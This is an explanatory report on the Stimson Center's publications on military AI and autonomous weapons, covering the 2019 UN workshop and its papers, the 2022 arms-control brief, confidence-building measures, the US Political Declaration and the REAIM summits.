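# The Stimson Center's Work on Military AI and Norms for Autonomous Weapons

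## The Stimson Center and its 2019 workshop on military AI

The Stimson Center is a nonpartisan think tank in Washington, D.C., that studies international security and convenes officials and experts on the subject. Barry Blechman and Michael Krepon founded it in 1989, and Rachel Stohl has led it as acting president since Brian Finlay's death in June 2026. Foundations, companies, individuals and governments fund it. Impala's *The Henry L Stimson Center*, a compilation of its finances, puts revenue in 2024 at $14.9 million, 36 percent of it from government grants. InfluenceWatch's *Henry L. Stimson Center* cites a Quincy Institute count of about $8.7 million from the US government, $11.6 million from foreign governments and $1.6 million from Pentagon contractors between 2019 and 2024. Some of these funders have a stake in how states regulate weapons. The Center's *Funding Policy* (2024) bars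 money from anyone who dictates its findings or restricts their publication, rules out classified research, and requires the Center to disclose its donors each year, with occasional exceptions for anonymous gifts. The Center's *2025 in Focus* (2025) describes several programs that write on weapons and global governance. The Conventional Defense Program follows arms transfers, the Converging Tech Program studies how AI and autonomous systems affect nuclear risk, and the Global Governance, Justice & Security program works on United Nations reform. The Strategic Foresight Hub also runs a fellowship on responsible AI with Microsoft. The Center's papers on military AI present their authors' views, and none sets out an institutional position.

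### Military AI, autonomous weapons and the UN forums

Military AI means any military use of artificial intelligence, such as software that predicts when a truck engine will fail, sorts drone footage or proposes targets. The term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS) is much narrower and covers weapons that, once someone activates them, can select and engage targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a single definition of LAWS. Decision-support systems give a commander information or a recommendation and leave the formal decision to a person, so a rule about autonomous weapons may not cover them, even where the commander approves everything they propose.

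States' options depend partly on the forum in which they meet. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty adopted in 1980, lets its members restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, by adding protocols that bind only the states that accept them. Members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade and could add a protocol on them, but by custom they act only by consensus. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), made up largely of government delegations, does the preparatory work. The group can discuss, draft and recommend, but it cannot make law, and a single objecting state can keep a recommendation out of its report.

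The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament and international security, includes every UN member and can adopt resolutions by majority vote. The resolutions then go to the full Assembly. They do not bind states, but they can request a report, set up consultations or open treaty negotiations over the objections of a minority, though that minority cannot be forced to join the treaty. The committee can also address a wider range of subjects, including nuclear weapons and military AI in general, whereas the CCW covers conventional weapons and its expert group deals with autonomous weapons.

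### The workshop and its papers

In August 2019 Stimson held a two-day workshop on military AI in this broad sense at UN headquarters in New York. Its partners were the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, a policy organization based in Iowa. The Swiss government paid for the project. Experts came from member states, industry, universities and research institutes. The organizers made sure to include technology firms because private companies were developing most of the technology. They published no list of participants, so readers cannot tell which governments or companies supported a view that the summary attributes to "participants", or how many did.

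Melanie Sisson, then a nonresident fellow in Stimson's Defense Strategy and Planning Program, wrote the summary, which appears on Stimson's website as *Multistakeholder Perspectives on the Potential Benefits, Risks, and Governance Options*. It opens the collection of workshop papers, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The cover bears the workshop's date, but the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2020) released the collection on June 3, 2020. The summary is followed by an introduction and three discussion papers, which are written from American, Chinese and Russian perspectives but are not government statements.

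Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, wrote the American paper. Scharre compares AI to electricity and expects militaries to put it into everything, which he does not find intrinsically concerning. He worries about particular uses, such as autonomous weapons and nuclear operations, and about what he calls brittleness, the tendency of AI systems to fail suddenly outside the conditions they were built for. The self-driving car company Waymo had driven over 10 million miles on public roads and was simulating another 10 million every day, but militaries have almost no data from real wars to test against, so a system may do well in every exercise and fail in combat.

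Scharre also argues that even a perfectly engineered autonomous system would pose a problem, because deploying one means deciding in advance what it should do in a crisis, and people are bad at predicting their own choices. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, US leaders resolved to attack if the Soviets shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba, but changed their minds when it happened. An autonomous system given the original instruction would have attacked. Scharre thinks arms control is infeasible for AI as a whole and conceivable for some applications, though hard to verify because inspectors cannot observe software the way they observe ships and missiles. He puts most weight on testing and on keeping people in overall operational control.

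The Chinese paper came from the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, a nongovernmental organization in Beijing, and the collection's introduction credits it to Wu Jinhuai. Wu counts speed among the biggest advantages of AI weapons and cites a simulated air battle in 2016 in which software flying an F-15 beat a human-piloted F-22. By the paper's figure, the software reacted 250 times faster than a human brain. Wu expects hypersonic weapons and massed drones to bring "flash wars" in which fighting between autonomous systems might be the only way out. Wu considers a legal framework for military AI urgent but thinks an agreement on controlling algorithms is unlikely while relations between the major powers stay as they are. More than 40 ethics codes already existed, but they do not fill the gap. According to a Chinese researcher whom Wu quotes, none covered more than 65 percent of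 the other proposals.

Vadim Kozyulin of the PIR Center, a Russian policy institute, is the most pessimistic of the three. He writes that Russia's defense industry treats autonomous weapons as a technical task and postpones the moral questions. He fears for strategic stability, the condition in which neither side has a serious incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, even in a crisis. Fleets of unmanned vessels could expose the submarines on which nuclear deterrence partly depends. Countries that cannot keep up may respond with cruder and more dangerous weapons. His example is Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered underwater drone, which can carry a thermonuclear warhead to an enemy's coast. Kozyulin does not think anyone can stop the development of military AI, so he proposes confidence-building measures modeled on the Vienna Document, a European agreement under which states exchange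 data on their major conventional weapons. States would disclose which unmanned systems they have, demonstrate new types and give notice of certain military activities.

Jennifer Spindel, a political scientist at the University of New Hampshire, wrote the introduction, which looks for common ground. Spindel reports that the authors agree on two nuclear questions: letting AI make launch decisions is probably unwise, and using it to improve early warning is promising. The second claim seems to overstate their agreement. Scharre says accurate warning could be stabilizing, but that surprise attacks are too rare to provide enough data on what precedes one. Kozyulin writes that using AI to assess and respond to threats would raise the risk of unintended conflict. The Chinese paper does not discuss nuclear early warning.

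### Opacity, trust and speed

In the summary, Sisson notes that autonomous weapons get the public attention because people can picture them easily. Participants spent much of their time on less visible dangers, many of which arise when a human is still formally in charge.

Participants reasoned that AI makes it possible to build systems so complex that even their operators struggle to understand them. An operator who cannot see how a system reached its answer has trouble knowing whether it is working as intended. Participants feared that operators would then trust the system because checking it had become too hard, rather than become more cautious, and that errors would be even less likely to come to light. The errors could be accidental, or an enemy could cause them by hacking the system or poisoning its data, which means corrupting the examples from which it learns. Designers can reduce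 the problem by giving transparency enough priority.

Automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output, makes this worse. According to the summary, one symptom is that decision makers reject information that contradicts or surprises them. Participants connected the bias to speed. A commander who wants to decide faster than an opponent, or who fears that the opponent already can, feels pressure to act on whatever the software has assembled. Combat could eventually become too fast for anyone to understand events, let alone direct them.

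A made-up case shows how speed and automation bias work together. Suppose a country's warning software reports five missiles eight minutes from an air base, but a sensor has mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. The system gives one false alarm a year, a real surprise attack comes once in fifty years, and the software never misses one. Over fifty years it will sound 51 alarms, 50 of them false, so a fault is by far the most likely explanation. But the commander trusts the software because it has been right in every exercise. When a radar crew reports an empty sky two minutes in, the commander shows automation bias by deciding that the crew's radar must be at fault. The mistake would become clear at minute eight, when nothing lands. But waiting would mean losing the aircraft on the ground if the alarm were real, so the commander orders a strike at minute six, and the other country's sensors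 detect a real attack.

Either cause alone would probably have left the commander a chance to recognize the false alarm. Given an hour, a commander who trusted the software completely would still have noticed that no missiles arrived. A more skeptical commander could have believed the radar crew within the six minutes.

The false alarm is based on a real one from September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected off cloud tops for five American intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought five missiles were oddly few for the start of a nuclear war and reported a malfunction. The episode proves that such alarms happen, but it is poor evidence for automation bias because Petrov rejected the system's warning. Scharre worries that operators of more complex and opaque systems will be less ready to do the same. He cites better evidence from an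 experiment in which people followed a robot the wrong way through a smoke-filled building during a simulated fire, even after hearing that the robot was broken.

His other example is less clear. In 2003 US Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British plane and then an American one, killing everyone aboard. Scharre says that humans were in the loop and failed to stop the accidents, which fits automation bias. Spindel describes the same system as working in an automated mode that lets it launch without human interaction, so the problem would be the authority people had given it beforehand. Scharre's reading calls for better training and displays, while Spindel's calls for limits on automatic fire.

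Participants saw another danger in linking many AI systems into one network. When a command system draws on several programs, each feeding the next, a bad output at the end may have started anywhere in the chain, and staff will find it harder to recognize a malfunction or trace its source. Participants also debated whether an attacker could use AI to corrupt command systems, including those that give early warning of nuclear attack, but the summary records no conclusion.

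Scharre uses the stock market to show what can happen when fast automated systems interact. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US stocks lost nearly 10 percent of their value in minutes, partly because trading algorithms reacted badly to unusual conditions. Two years later, a runaway algorithm cost the trading firm Knight Capital $460 million in 45 minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too quickly. No regulator can halt a war, so states would have to build similar safeguards into their own systems. The analogy has limits. Scharre himself notes that militaries have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons, since a system that escapes its operators' control is of little use to them. Speed can also help. Spindel points out that software that identifies a threat sooner gives people more time to think, so the effect depends on whether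 commanders use that time to deliberate or forgo it to act first.

Competition encourages the second choice. Participants worried less about lone attackers, who cannot use AI tools at large scale, than about an arms race between states, which they expected to waste money and make each side see the other's programs as threats. They also noted that militaries were still learning what AI was good for. Competition at that stage favors whoever deploys first, even without testing, and gives everyone a reason to hide their work. Scharre doubts that the situation resembled earlier arms races, in which states spent more and more on battleships or nuclear weapons, because commercial firms drive most of the innovation in AI, but he also warns of a "race to the bottom on safety".

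The workshop summary reports what participants said over two days. It does not test their claims or estimate how likely any of these failures is, and participants themselves cautioned against alarmism. Militaries have since used AI to assist with decisions, as participants expected. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran and used AI tools to synthesize intelligence, help prioritize targets and build strike packages. This makes the worry about unchecked machine output more pressing, but it does not establish that automation bias or haste caused any particular error.

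### Benefits, proposals and a disagreement about law

Participants wanted the uses of military AI to be considered alongside its risks. AI can take over "dull, dirty, and dangerous" jobs, reduce the cost of logistics and collect data in places where people cannot go. They thought it had already improved intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, giving commanders more and better information for purposes from equipment maintenance to limiting civilian harm. Sisson's summary also briefly mentions a more speculative hope that AI might help peacekeeping by communicating military actors' capabilities and intentions more effectively.

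Their practical proposals concentrate on the stage before a system reaches the field:

- Industry, governments and diplomats should develop common terms, since even "autonomy" had no settled meaning.
- Software companies should agree on best practices in programming, and both companies and governments should use test protocols.
- Governments should be open about new AI-based military capabilities.
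- Engineers should learn more about international relations and policymaking, and officials and officers more about what AI systems can do and how they fail.
- Weapons-review committees should include members from the private sector.

Most of these are modest and would be useful under almost any view of the risks. Openness about capabilities is harder, because governments would have to give up the secrecy that participants said competition encourages. A state that believes deploying first brings an advantage has little reason to announce what it is about to deploy. Kozyulin's plan for exchanging data on unmanned systems makes the idea more concrete, but the summary does not say who would check the declarations or what a state would get in return for making one.

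The proposal on weapons reviews also needs some care. Treaties require many states to examine whether a new weapon would break international law before they adopt it. Engineers from the companies that build AI could point out weaknesses in a system that government lawyers on a review committee would miss, but they would also have a commercial interest.

The participants disagreed about whether current international law could govern every aspect of military AI. Those who doubted it thought that certain features of the technology might fit badly into international humanitarian law, which requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. They added that applying existing rules to the new systems might have unintended consequences. Sisson does not record which features they had in mind or how the participants who were satisfied with the law answered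 them.

The Chinese paper shows more clearly what was in dispute. It asks whether the principles of distinction and proportionality will apply to AI weapons at all, whether such weapons need their own rules, and whether the manufacturer or the user is responsible for the damage they cause. Defenders of existing law have a strong case on the first question, because a commander who may not attack a hospital may not attack it with an AI-guided missile either. Those who doubt that existing law is enough have their strongest case on responsibility. If an officer approves a strike in good faith on the advice of software that has mistaken a school bus for a military vehicle, the rule against attacking civilians is clear, but it may be unclear whom to hold accountable for the deaths. The workshop did not settle whether the remedy is a new treaty or clearer duties for commanders and suppliers under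 the present rules.

The participants generally agreed that industry self-regulation, transparency and confidence-building measures, and intergovernmental approaches would all eventually be necessary. Both camps could accept this because it neither committed anyone to a new treaty nor ruled one out. They also agreed that the UN system offers useful platforms for the discussion. The summary lists uncertainty about the proper venue among the main obstacles to governing military AI, but does not recommend a venue.

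## The 2022 proposal to widen arms control

In October 2022, eight months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Stimson published the policy brief *Bolstering Arms Control in a Contested Geopolitical Environment*. Moodie and Zhang (2022) argue that agreements to limit weapons still serve rival powers and that many more states and organizations should help make them. Michael Moodie, a distinguished fellow at Stimson, had held senior posts at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Jerry Zhang was a master's student at Georgetown University and a former Stimson intern.

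Moodie and Zhang mention autonomous weapons in only three sentences, as part of a general argument, and spend far longer on nuclear treaties, China's rise and chemical attacks in Syria. Air & Space Forces Magazine's news story about the brief, headlined *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits*, gives the impression that these weapons are the main subject.

Arms control was in poor shape in 2022. The Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, had produced no meaningful agreement in more than twenty years. The United States, Russia or both had abandoned treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and observation flights. New START, one of the last treaties limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, was due to expire in 2026. It expired that February, as Messmer notes in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026).

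### Four reasons for arms control

Moodie and Zhang first argue that arms control steadies relations between great powers. Cold War negotiations gave American and Soviet officials personal contacts and a better understanding of each other's thinking, which helped even while the rivalry continued. Moodie and Zhang do not mention AI here, but their argument is relevant to it because governments may find it harder to judge one another's strength as military power moves into software. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who also wrote the American paper for the 2019 workshop, make this point in the Center for a New American Security report *AI and International Stability* (2021), though they add that AI could also improve the intelligence governments collect.

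Arms control can also prevent arms races, which cost a great deal and leave both sides less secure. Moodie and Zhang list AI and autonomous weapons among the technologies in which countries have increased investment. Horowitz and Scharre noted in 2021 that military spending on AI was still modest. If the greater danger is the "race to the bottom on safety" that Scharre described in his workshop paper, a treaty that capped the number of weapons would do little to prevent it.

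The third reason is the spread of advanced weapons. Armed groups in Syria, Libya and Yemen already use drones that were once state of the art, and Moodie and Zhang fear that terrorists and criminals will acquire newer technologies. They warn that without a multilateral agreement on weapons such as LAWS, competition could intensify and wars could become more destructive. They call the spread to such groups "vertical proliferation", but the usual term is horizontal proliferation; vertical proliferation is when a state that already has a weapon builds more or better ones. The two need different remedies, since export controls may keep a drone from a militia but do not stop a major power from enlarging its own fleet.

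The 2022 proposal's last reason for widening arms control is the danger of war by accident or miscalculation, which is where AI matters most. The proposal raises the possibility that AI in a future chain of command could plunge the world into a devastating war by mistake. This concern applies to decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons. It also gives rivals the clearest reason to cooperate, because even a government that hopes to win an arms race doesn't want to enter a war by accident.

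### What the First Committee votes can show

Moodie and Zhang counted votes in the First Committee's session of October and November 2021 to show how far apart the major powers were. The committee considered 61 resolutions and voted on 33. The United States and China voted differently on 26 of those 33, or almost four in five.

That figure leaves out the 28 resolutions that never came to a vote. States usually adopt a resolution without a vote when nobody objects strongly enough to ask for one. If all 28 passed that way, the United States and China had no recorded disagreement on 35 of the 61 resolutions, or 57 percent.

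The count must also treat an abstention or absence as a separate position. Russia voted with the United States 15 times and with China 16 times, so the three pairs of countries agreed 38 times in all. If every country had voted yes or no on all 33 resolutions, each resolution would have produced either one or three agreeing pairs, and the total would be an odd number. All three countries must therefore have taken different positions on at least one resolution, which is possible only if one of them abstained or was absent. Some of the 26 differences between the United States and China may then be mild, with one country in favor and the other abstaining.

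The Russian figures are another reason for caution. They put Russia about as close to the United States as to China a few months before the invasion of Ukraine, which suggests that such counts are a poor measure of political alignment. The tally also covers only one year and gives every subject the same weight. It shows that the United States and China often disagreed publicly when voting on resolutions, but not whether they would accept a hotline or a rule for drones at sea.

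### Engaging the major powers

Moodie and Zhang considered cooperation among the major powers necessary for any large success. They expected none from Russia for the foreseeable future but saw more hope in China, although China regarded American proposals as unfair because its nuclear arsenal was much smaller. They advised Western governments to appeal to China's interest in avoiding a costly arms race in Asia and to its self-image as a responsible power. They recommended that the United States begin with crisis management and confidence-building, including codes of behavior for places such as the South China Sea, and work toward treaties later. They also urged it to repair the damage from its withdrawals from agreements and rebuild support for arms control in both American parties.

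Presidents Trump and Xi have since taken a step of this kind. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, they gave priority to a hotline for reporting AI incidents and set a November deadline for follow-on technical talks, according to *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026), an essay from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Tom Shugart writes that China had frequently rebuffed American efforts to restore military links and seemed to treat contact as a reward for less hostile behavior. On that view, China could leave the hotline unanswered in a crisis.

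### Confidence-building measures for military AI

Moodie and Zhang name few concrete measures for AI, and the 2019 workshop had endorsed transparency without settling the details. Horowitz and Scharre are more specific, though they present their ideas as options to study. States could:

- agree on rules for encounters between autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union;
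- mark autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals;
- keep them out of certain areas;
- publish how they test military AI, without revealing what it can do;
- promise that humans will make every decision to launch nuclear weapons.

Most of these have drawbacks. A state that teaches others to test their systems well may face more reliable enemy weapons. Governments would also struggle to agree on closed areas, because both sides often claim the riskiest places.

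At a workshop in May 2024, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) asked delegates from a group of states to score proposals from 1 (none) to 4 (high) for political acceptability and likely impact. Puscas reports the results in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, and the table gives the average scores for six of the proposals.

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
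|---|---|---|
| Commit to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The most acceptable measure is one that a government can carry out alone. Delegates expected more from agreed principles for high-risk uses, but found them harder to accept. Military talks rated well for both acceptability and expected benefit, which supports Moodie and Zhang's advice to start with them. The sample was small and does not represent the UN membership, and many of the scores differ only slightly. Puscas suggests that some states may have rated the code of conduct lower because they want a binding treaty on autonomous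 weapons and fear that a voluntary code would weaken their case.

#### An encounter at sea

The value of such rules is clear for uncrewed vessels, which have no captain aboard to explain a sudden turn. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a rival may not know whether any human intended an autonomous system's actions.

In a hypothetical case, uncrewed vessels from states A and B meet 1,000 times while patrolling a disputed strait. B has ordered its vessel to harass A's in 100 of these meetings, and B's vessel is on ordinary business in the other 900. With no rule in force, B's vessel comes within a kilometer of A's in 80 of the harassment meetings. It also does so in 360 of the ordinary ones, because its survey route happens to lead that way. A's operators therefore see 440 close approaches, of which only 18 percent are hostile, and they cannot tell which.

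Now suppose both states agree to stay a kilometer apart unless they first announce an approach on a shared radio frequency. Harassing vessels ignore the rule and still come close 80 times. Ordinary vessels break it only when something fails, say 18 times. A's operators see 98 unannounced approaches, 82 percent of them hostile.

The rule has removed 342 innocent approaches that A might have mistaken for threats. It has also made the remaining 18 more dangerous, because A now has good reason to suspect any vessel that comes close without warning. B therefore needs a quick way to report that it has lost control of a vessel, as Shugart also recommends. These reports will work only as long as B does not use them to disguise harassment.

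An agreed distance also helps B interpret a warning from A's vessel. Without a rule, the warning might be the start of an attack, but once both sides know the distance, a warning at one kilometer looks like A enforcing the agreement. Advance notice helps in a similar way. If B has announced a survey for Tuesday, A expects a vessel there that day and can reserve its suspicion for unannounced vessels.

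#### The problem of verification

Software remains hard to verify, as Scharre warned in his workshop paper. Shugart accepts this but writes that states can see where a vessel is, how it moves, what lights and markings it carries, what it broadcasts and sometimes whether it is armed. They cannot readily tell whether a person is steering it, when its program allows it to fire or whether it carries a nuclear weapon.

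Horowitz and Scharre reply that states can write rules about conduct, because a vessel's behavior is visible even if its code is not. Observers can see whether a vessel follows the one-kilometer rule. Horowitz and Scharre's own proposal to mark autonomous systems is harder to verify, because observers can see a marking but can't tell whether it is accurate. Shugart acknowledges the same weakness in his recommendation that neither side put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. Good conduct on an ordinary patrol also reveals little about what a vessel's software will do under fire.

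A state may also break a rule even when everyone can check compliance. The Incidents at Sea Agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions, but Soviet warships still shouldered American ones in the 1980s. Shugart does not think such measures would have stopped the Russian aircraft that interfered with an American drone over the Black Sea in March 2023 and collided with it. He expects that one or both sides might set the rules aside in a full crisis, but he argues that rules that prevent accidents in ordinary times make such a crisis less likely.

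Trust is another difficulty for the plan to start small with China. Western governments usually see confidence-building as a way to create trust, but Shugart finds that China tends to want trust before it will cooperate on verification. Conduct rules may suit both sides because each can check compliance with its own radar and cameras, without admitting inspectors.

Measures that rely on states' own reports are weaker. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to exchange information every year, but Puscas describes their submissions as scant and inconsistent. Some reports contain honest mistakes, which can raise suspicion when the exchange is meant to reduce it. A register of military AI systems would face the same problem, and other states would find its entries harder to check than a vessel's position.

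### Smaller states, companies and citizens' groups

Moodie and Zhang want arms control to involve smaller states, scientists, industry and civil society. They concede that these participants have little direct influence on the great powers, but believe this wider group can change what the world regards as acceptable. Their main example is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 countries voted to adopt after years of work by campaigners. No nuclear-armed state supports the treaty, but Moodie and Zhang hope it will change attitudes over time, as they believe similar campaigns did for landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers.

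Wider participation can also strain the states it is meant to help. The proposal for a new UN expert group scored lowest in UNIDIR's survey, and Puscas thinks this may be partly because small delegations lack the staff for another set of meetings. States invited to take part would also need training and funding.

Moodie and Zhang cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for involving industry. Chemical companies worked with its negotiators on verification and protecting confidential information. The case for including AI companies is at least as strong because, as Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, their design choices shape these systems long before any military deploys them. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026) provides voluntary guidelines for these companies.

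The danger is regulatory capture, in which companies gain undue influence over the rules meant to restrain them. Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun set out this objection in SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026). They argue that formal control does not guarantee independent judgment, even though states insist that they alone will make the decisions. If a company tells negotiators that its targeting software cannot keep a full record of its recommendations, officials without engineers of their own cannot tell whether this is a technical limit or an expense the company would like to avoid.

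Blanchard and Bruun accept a role for companies, whose knowledge can keep rules technically realistic. But they want states to have "informed authority", which means setting the terms of industry's involvement and knowing enough to judge its advice. This is hard for the smaller states that Moodie and Zhang hope to bring in, since many have few AI specialists in government.

### Consensus and formal treaties

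Moodie and Zhang also question arms control's insistence on consensus, which governs the CCW's talks on autonomous weapons as well. They argue that it exposes necessary action to the "tyranny of a single opponent", but they raise this as a problem to think through and do not propose a new rule. As a counterexample, they cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose members voted by majority to create a mechanism for identifying who was responsible for confirmed chemical attacks.

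The example supports a narrower conclusion than Moodie and Zhang draw. Members of that organization had already joined a treaty and accepted its voting rules, so a majority could give an existing body a new task. But the main developers of autonomous weapons could stay out of a new treaty, which would then leave the most important arsenals untouched, as the nuclear ban has so far. Moodie and Zhang's own view that success depends on the major powers supports this narrower reading. Consensus gives those powers a reason to keep taking part in the talks, but it also lets any one of them block the result.

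The other habit is reliance on formal, legally binding treaties. Moodie and Zhang would let interested states try new ways of sharing information and promote those that prove useful. Shugart describes how this might work for uncrewed craft. The United States and its allies would first declare the rules they intend to follow. The United States would then negotiate a minimal version with China through existing maritime talks and add more demanding rules later. No opponent could veto the first step, and China could watch how the rules worked before deciding whether to accept any. The arrangement would also be easy to leave because either side could suspend almost all of the rules at any time.

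## The US Political Declaration and the REAIM summits, 2023 to 2026

In February 2023, the United States presented the Political Declaration, a list of good practices for military AI, and asked other governments to endorse it. This was roughly what Moodie and Zhang had recommended four months earlier, when they urged interested states to experiment without waiting for consensus or a formal treaty. US officials presented the Declaration in The Hague at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), part of a separate process that the Netherlands began with South Korea. Neither the Declaration nor any of the summit documents is legally binding.

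Stimson appears to have published no paper specifically about the Declaration or the summits. However, South Asian Voices, its online platform for South Asian policy, has covered AI decision-support systems, which the Declaration and the summit documents include. According to an April 2026 article on the platform, India used AI-enabled tools to combine past intelligence with live surveillance to support targeting decisions during Operation Sindoor, its military operation against Pakistan in May 2025.

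### What endorsing states agree to do

The final text of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* dates from November 2023. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the Declaration covers payroll and recruiting software as well as weapons. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped develop the Declaration, but Chris Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army, did not.

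The Declaration has ten measures, some of them very general. The more specific ones are that states should:

- use legal reviews or similar steps to keep military AI within international law;
- have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems;
- minimize unintended bias;
- let their own defense personnel audit a system's data, design and documentation;
- train the people who use or approve a system to understand its limits and resist automation bias;
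- give each system a well-defined use and test it for that use throughout its life;
- add safeguards, such as the ability to detect unintended behavior and to disengage or deactivate the system.

The word "unintended" in the measure on bias is deliberate, because a military might want some biases. Steene and Jenks give the example of an army short of air-defense officers, which might want its promotion software to favor them. Their model for senior oversight is a Pentagon directive that requires high-level approval for most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

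Suppose an army buys software that finds rocket launchers in drone footage. It defines the use as daytime searches in open desert and tests the software there. The army's auditors discover that the training images include no cities, and instructors tell the operators. When the front moves into a town, the software starts flagging delivery trucks as rocket launchers. The operators know why, so they distrust the matches, and the unit switches the software off.

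Each step in this case depends on the army's own judgment. The Declaration sets no acceptable rate of false matches, and a commander who kept using the software in the town could argue that the military need justified it. Six of the ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", which leaves the standard to each government. Steene and Jenks add that the audit provision gives no rights to anyone outside a state's defense establishment, so other countries have no way to check.

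The February 2023 version of the US Political Declaration had twelve principles. In *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* (2024), Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the revision condensed them to ten. Kahn notes that the new text added language on automation bias and the use of AI to protect civilians. It dropped the provision on nuclear weapons decisions.

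This was a substantial loss, since false warning of a nuclear attack was among the gravest dangers participants discussed at Stimson's 2019 workshop. Steene and Jenks do not explain the removal. Kahn proposed a separate commitment among the nuclear powers and thought it "could be an easy win", because the United States, France and the United Kingdom already accepted the principle of human control in practice. But those three are allies, and the commitment would matter most between rivals.

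The United States and China have since moved a little closer on the broader question. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). "Involved" could describe an officer who examines each target or one who approves a hundred at a time.

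### Endorsements and the change of administration

The Declaration had no announced supporters for eight months. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), in the American Journal of International Law, still reported none at the end of October 2023. On November 1, Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states. Kahn gives the figure as 31, perhaps leaving out the United States. By mid-November there were 47, according to Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*.

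Growth then slowed, and Kahn counted 49 endorsing states in January 2024. They came from all five UN regional groups and included Singapore, a leader in AI development, and Malawi, which hoped to use AI to speed up its digitalization. Neither China nor Russia was among them.

The United States planned regular meetings of the endorsing states, beginning in early 2024, where they would share lessons and help one another carry out the measures. It has since suspended its efforts on the Declaration, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The Trump administration does not appear to have formally withdrawn the US endorsement, but the suspension may have a similar effect to withdrawal, because the text commits endorsing states to continued discussions without making anyone responsible for convening them.

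### The three summits

The REAIM summits include companies, universities and civil society as well as governments, which is close to the wider participation that Moodie and Zhang wanted. The summits' outcome documents have become more detailed, but the latest has fewer endorsements than either of the previous two.

| Summit | Outcome document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
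| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

About 2,000 people attended the summit in The Hague, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. Every permanent member of the UN Security Council supported the Call to Action except Russia, which the organizers had not invited. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse it. Governments could accept it easily because it mostly committed them to further dialogue and invited them to write national strategies. Kahn considers it much less substantial than the Declaration.

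Delegates from more than 90 countries attended the REAIM summit in Seoul. Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) describes the summit as one of the few places where American and Chinese officials met to discuss the global governance of military AI. The summit's Blueprint for Action called for responsible use throughout a system's life and compliance with international law. China took part in the summit but did not endorse the Blueprint.

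The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on February 4 and 5, 2026, after a delay of several months. Of the 85 states that attended, only 35 endorsed the outcome document at the time, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Three weeks later, the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore counted 40 endorsements in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45 states, including Pakistan but not India.

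Neither the United States nor China was among the endorsing countries. Horowitz and Kahn write in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that both also sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul.

*Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026) invites states to keep audit trails, report incidents, designate a national official for responsible military AI and train operators before they use a system in the field. It also recommends that decision-support systems support human judgment rather than replace it, which was the main concern of the 2019 workshop. It mentions that artificial superintelligence could outpace methods for checking whether systems are safe. But several of the recommendations are cautiously worded. For example, states should "consider" risk assessments and share information on their policies where this is consistent with national security.

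The drafters also left out some of the more ambitious ideas. According to RSIS, the text includes only two of the five core recommendations that a Global Commission on REAIM made in September 2025. It omits a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS is not surprised by the first omission, since every nuclear-armed state had voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons.

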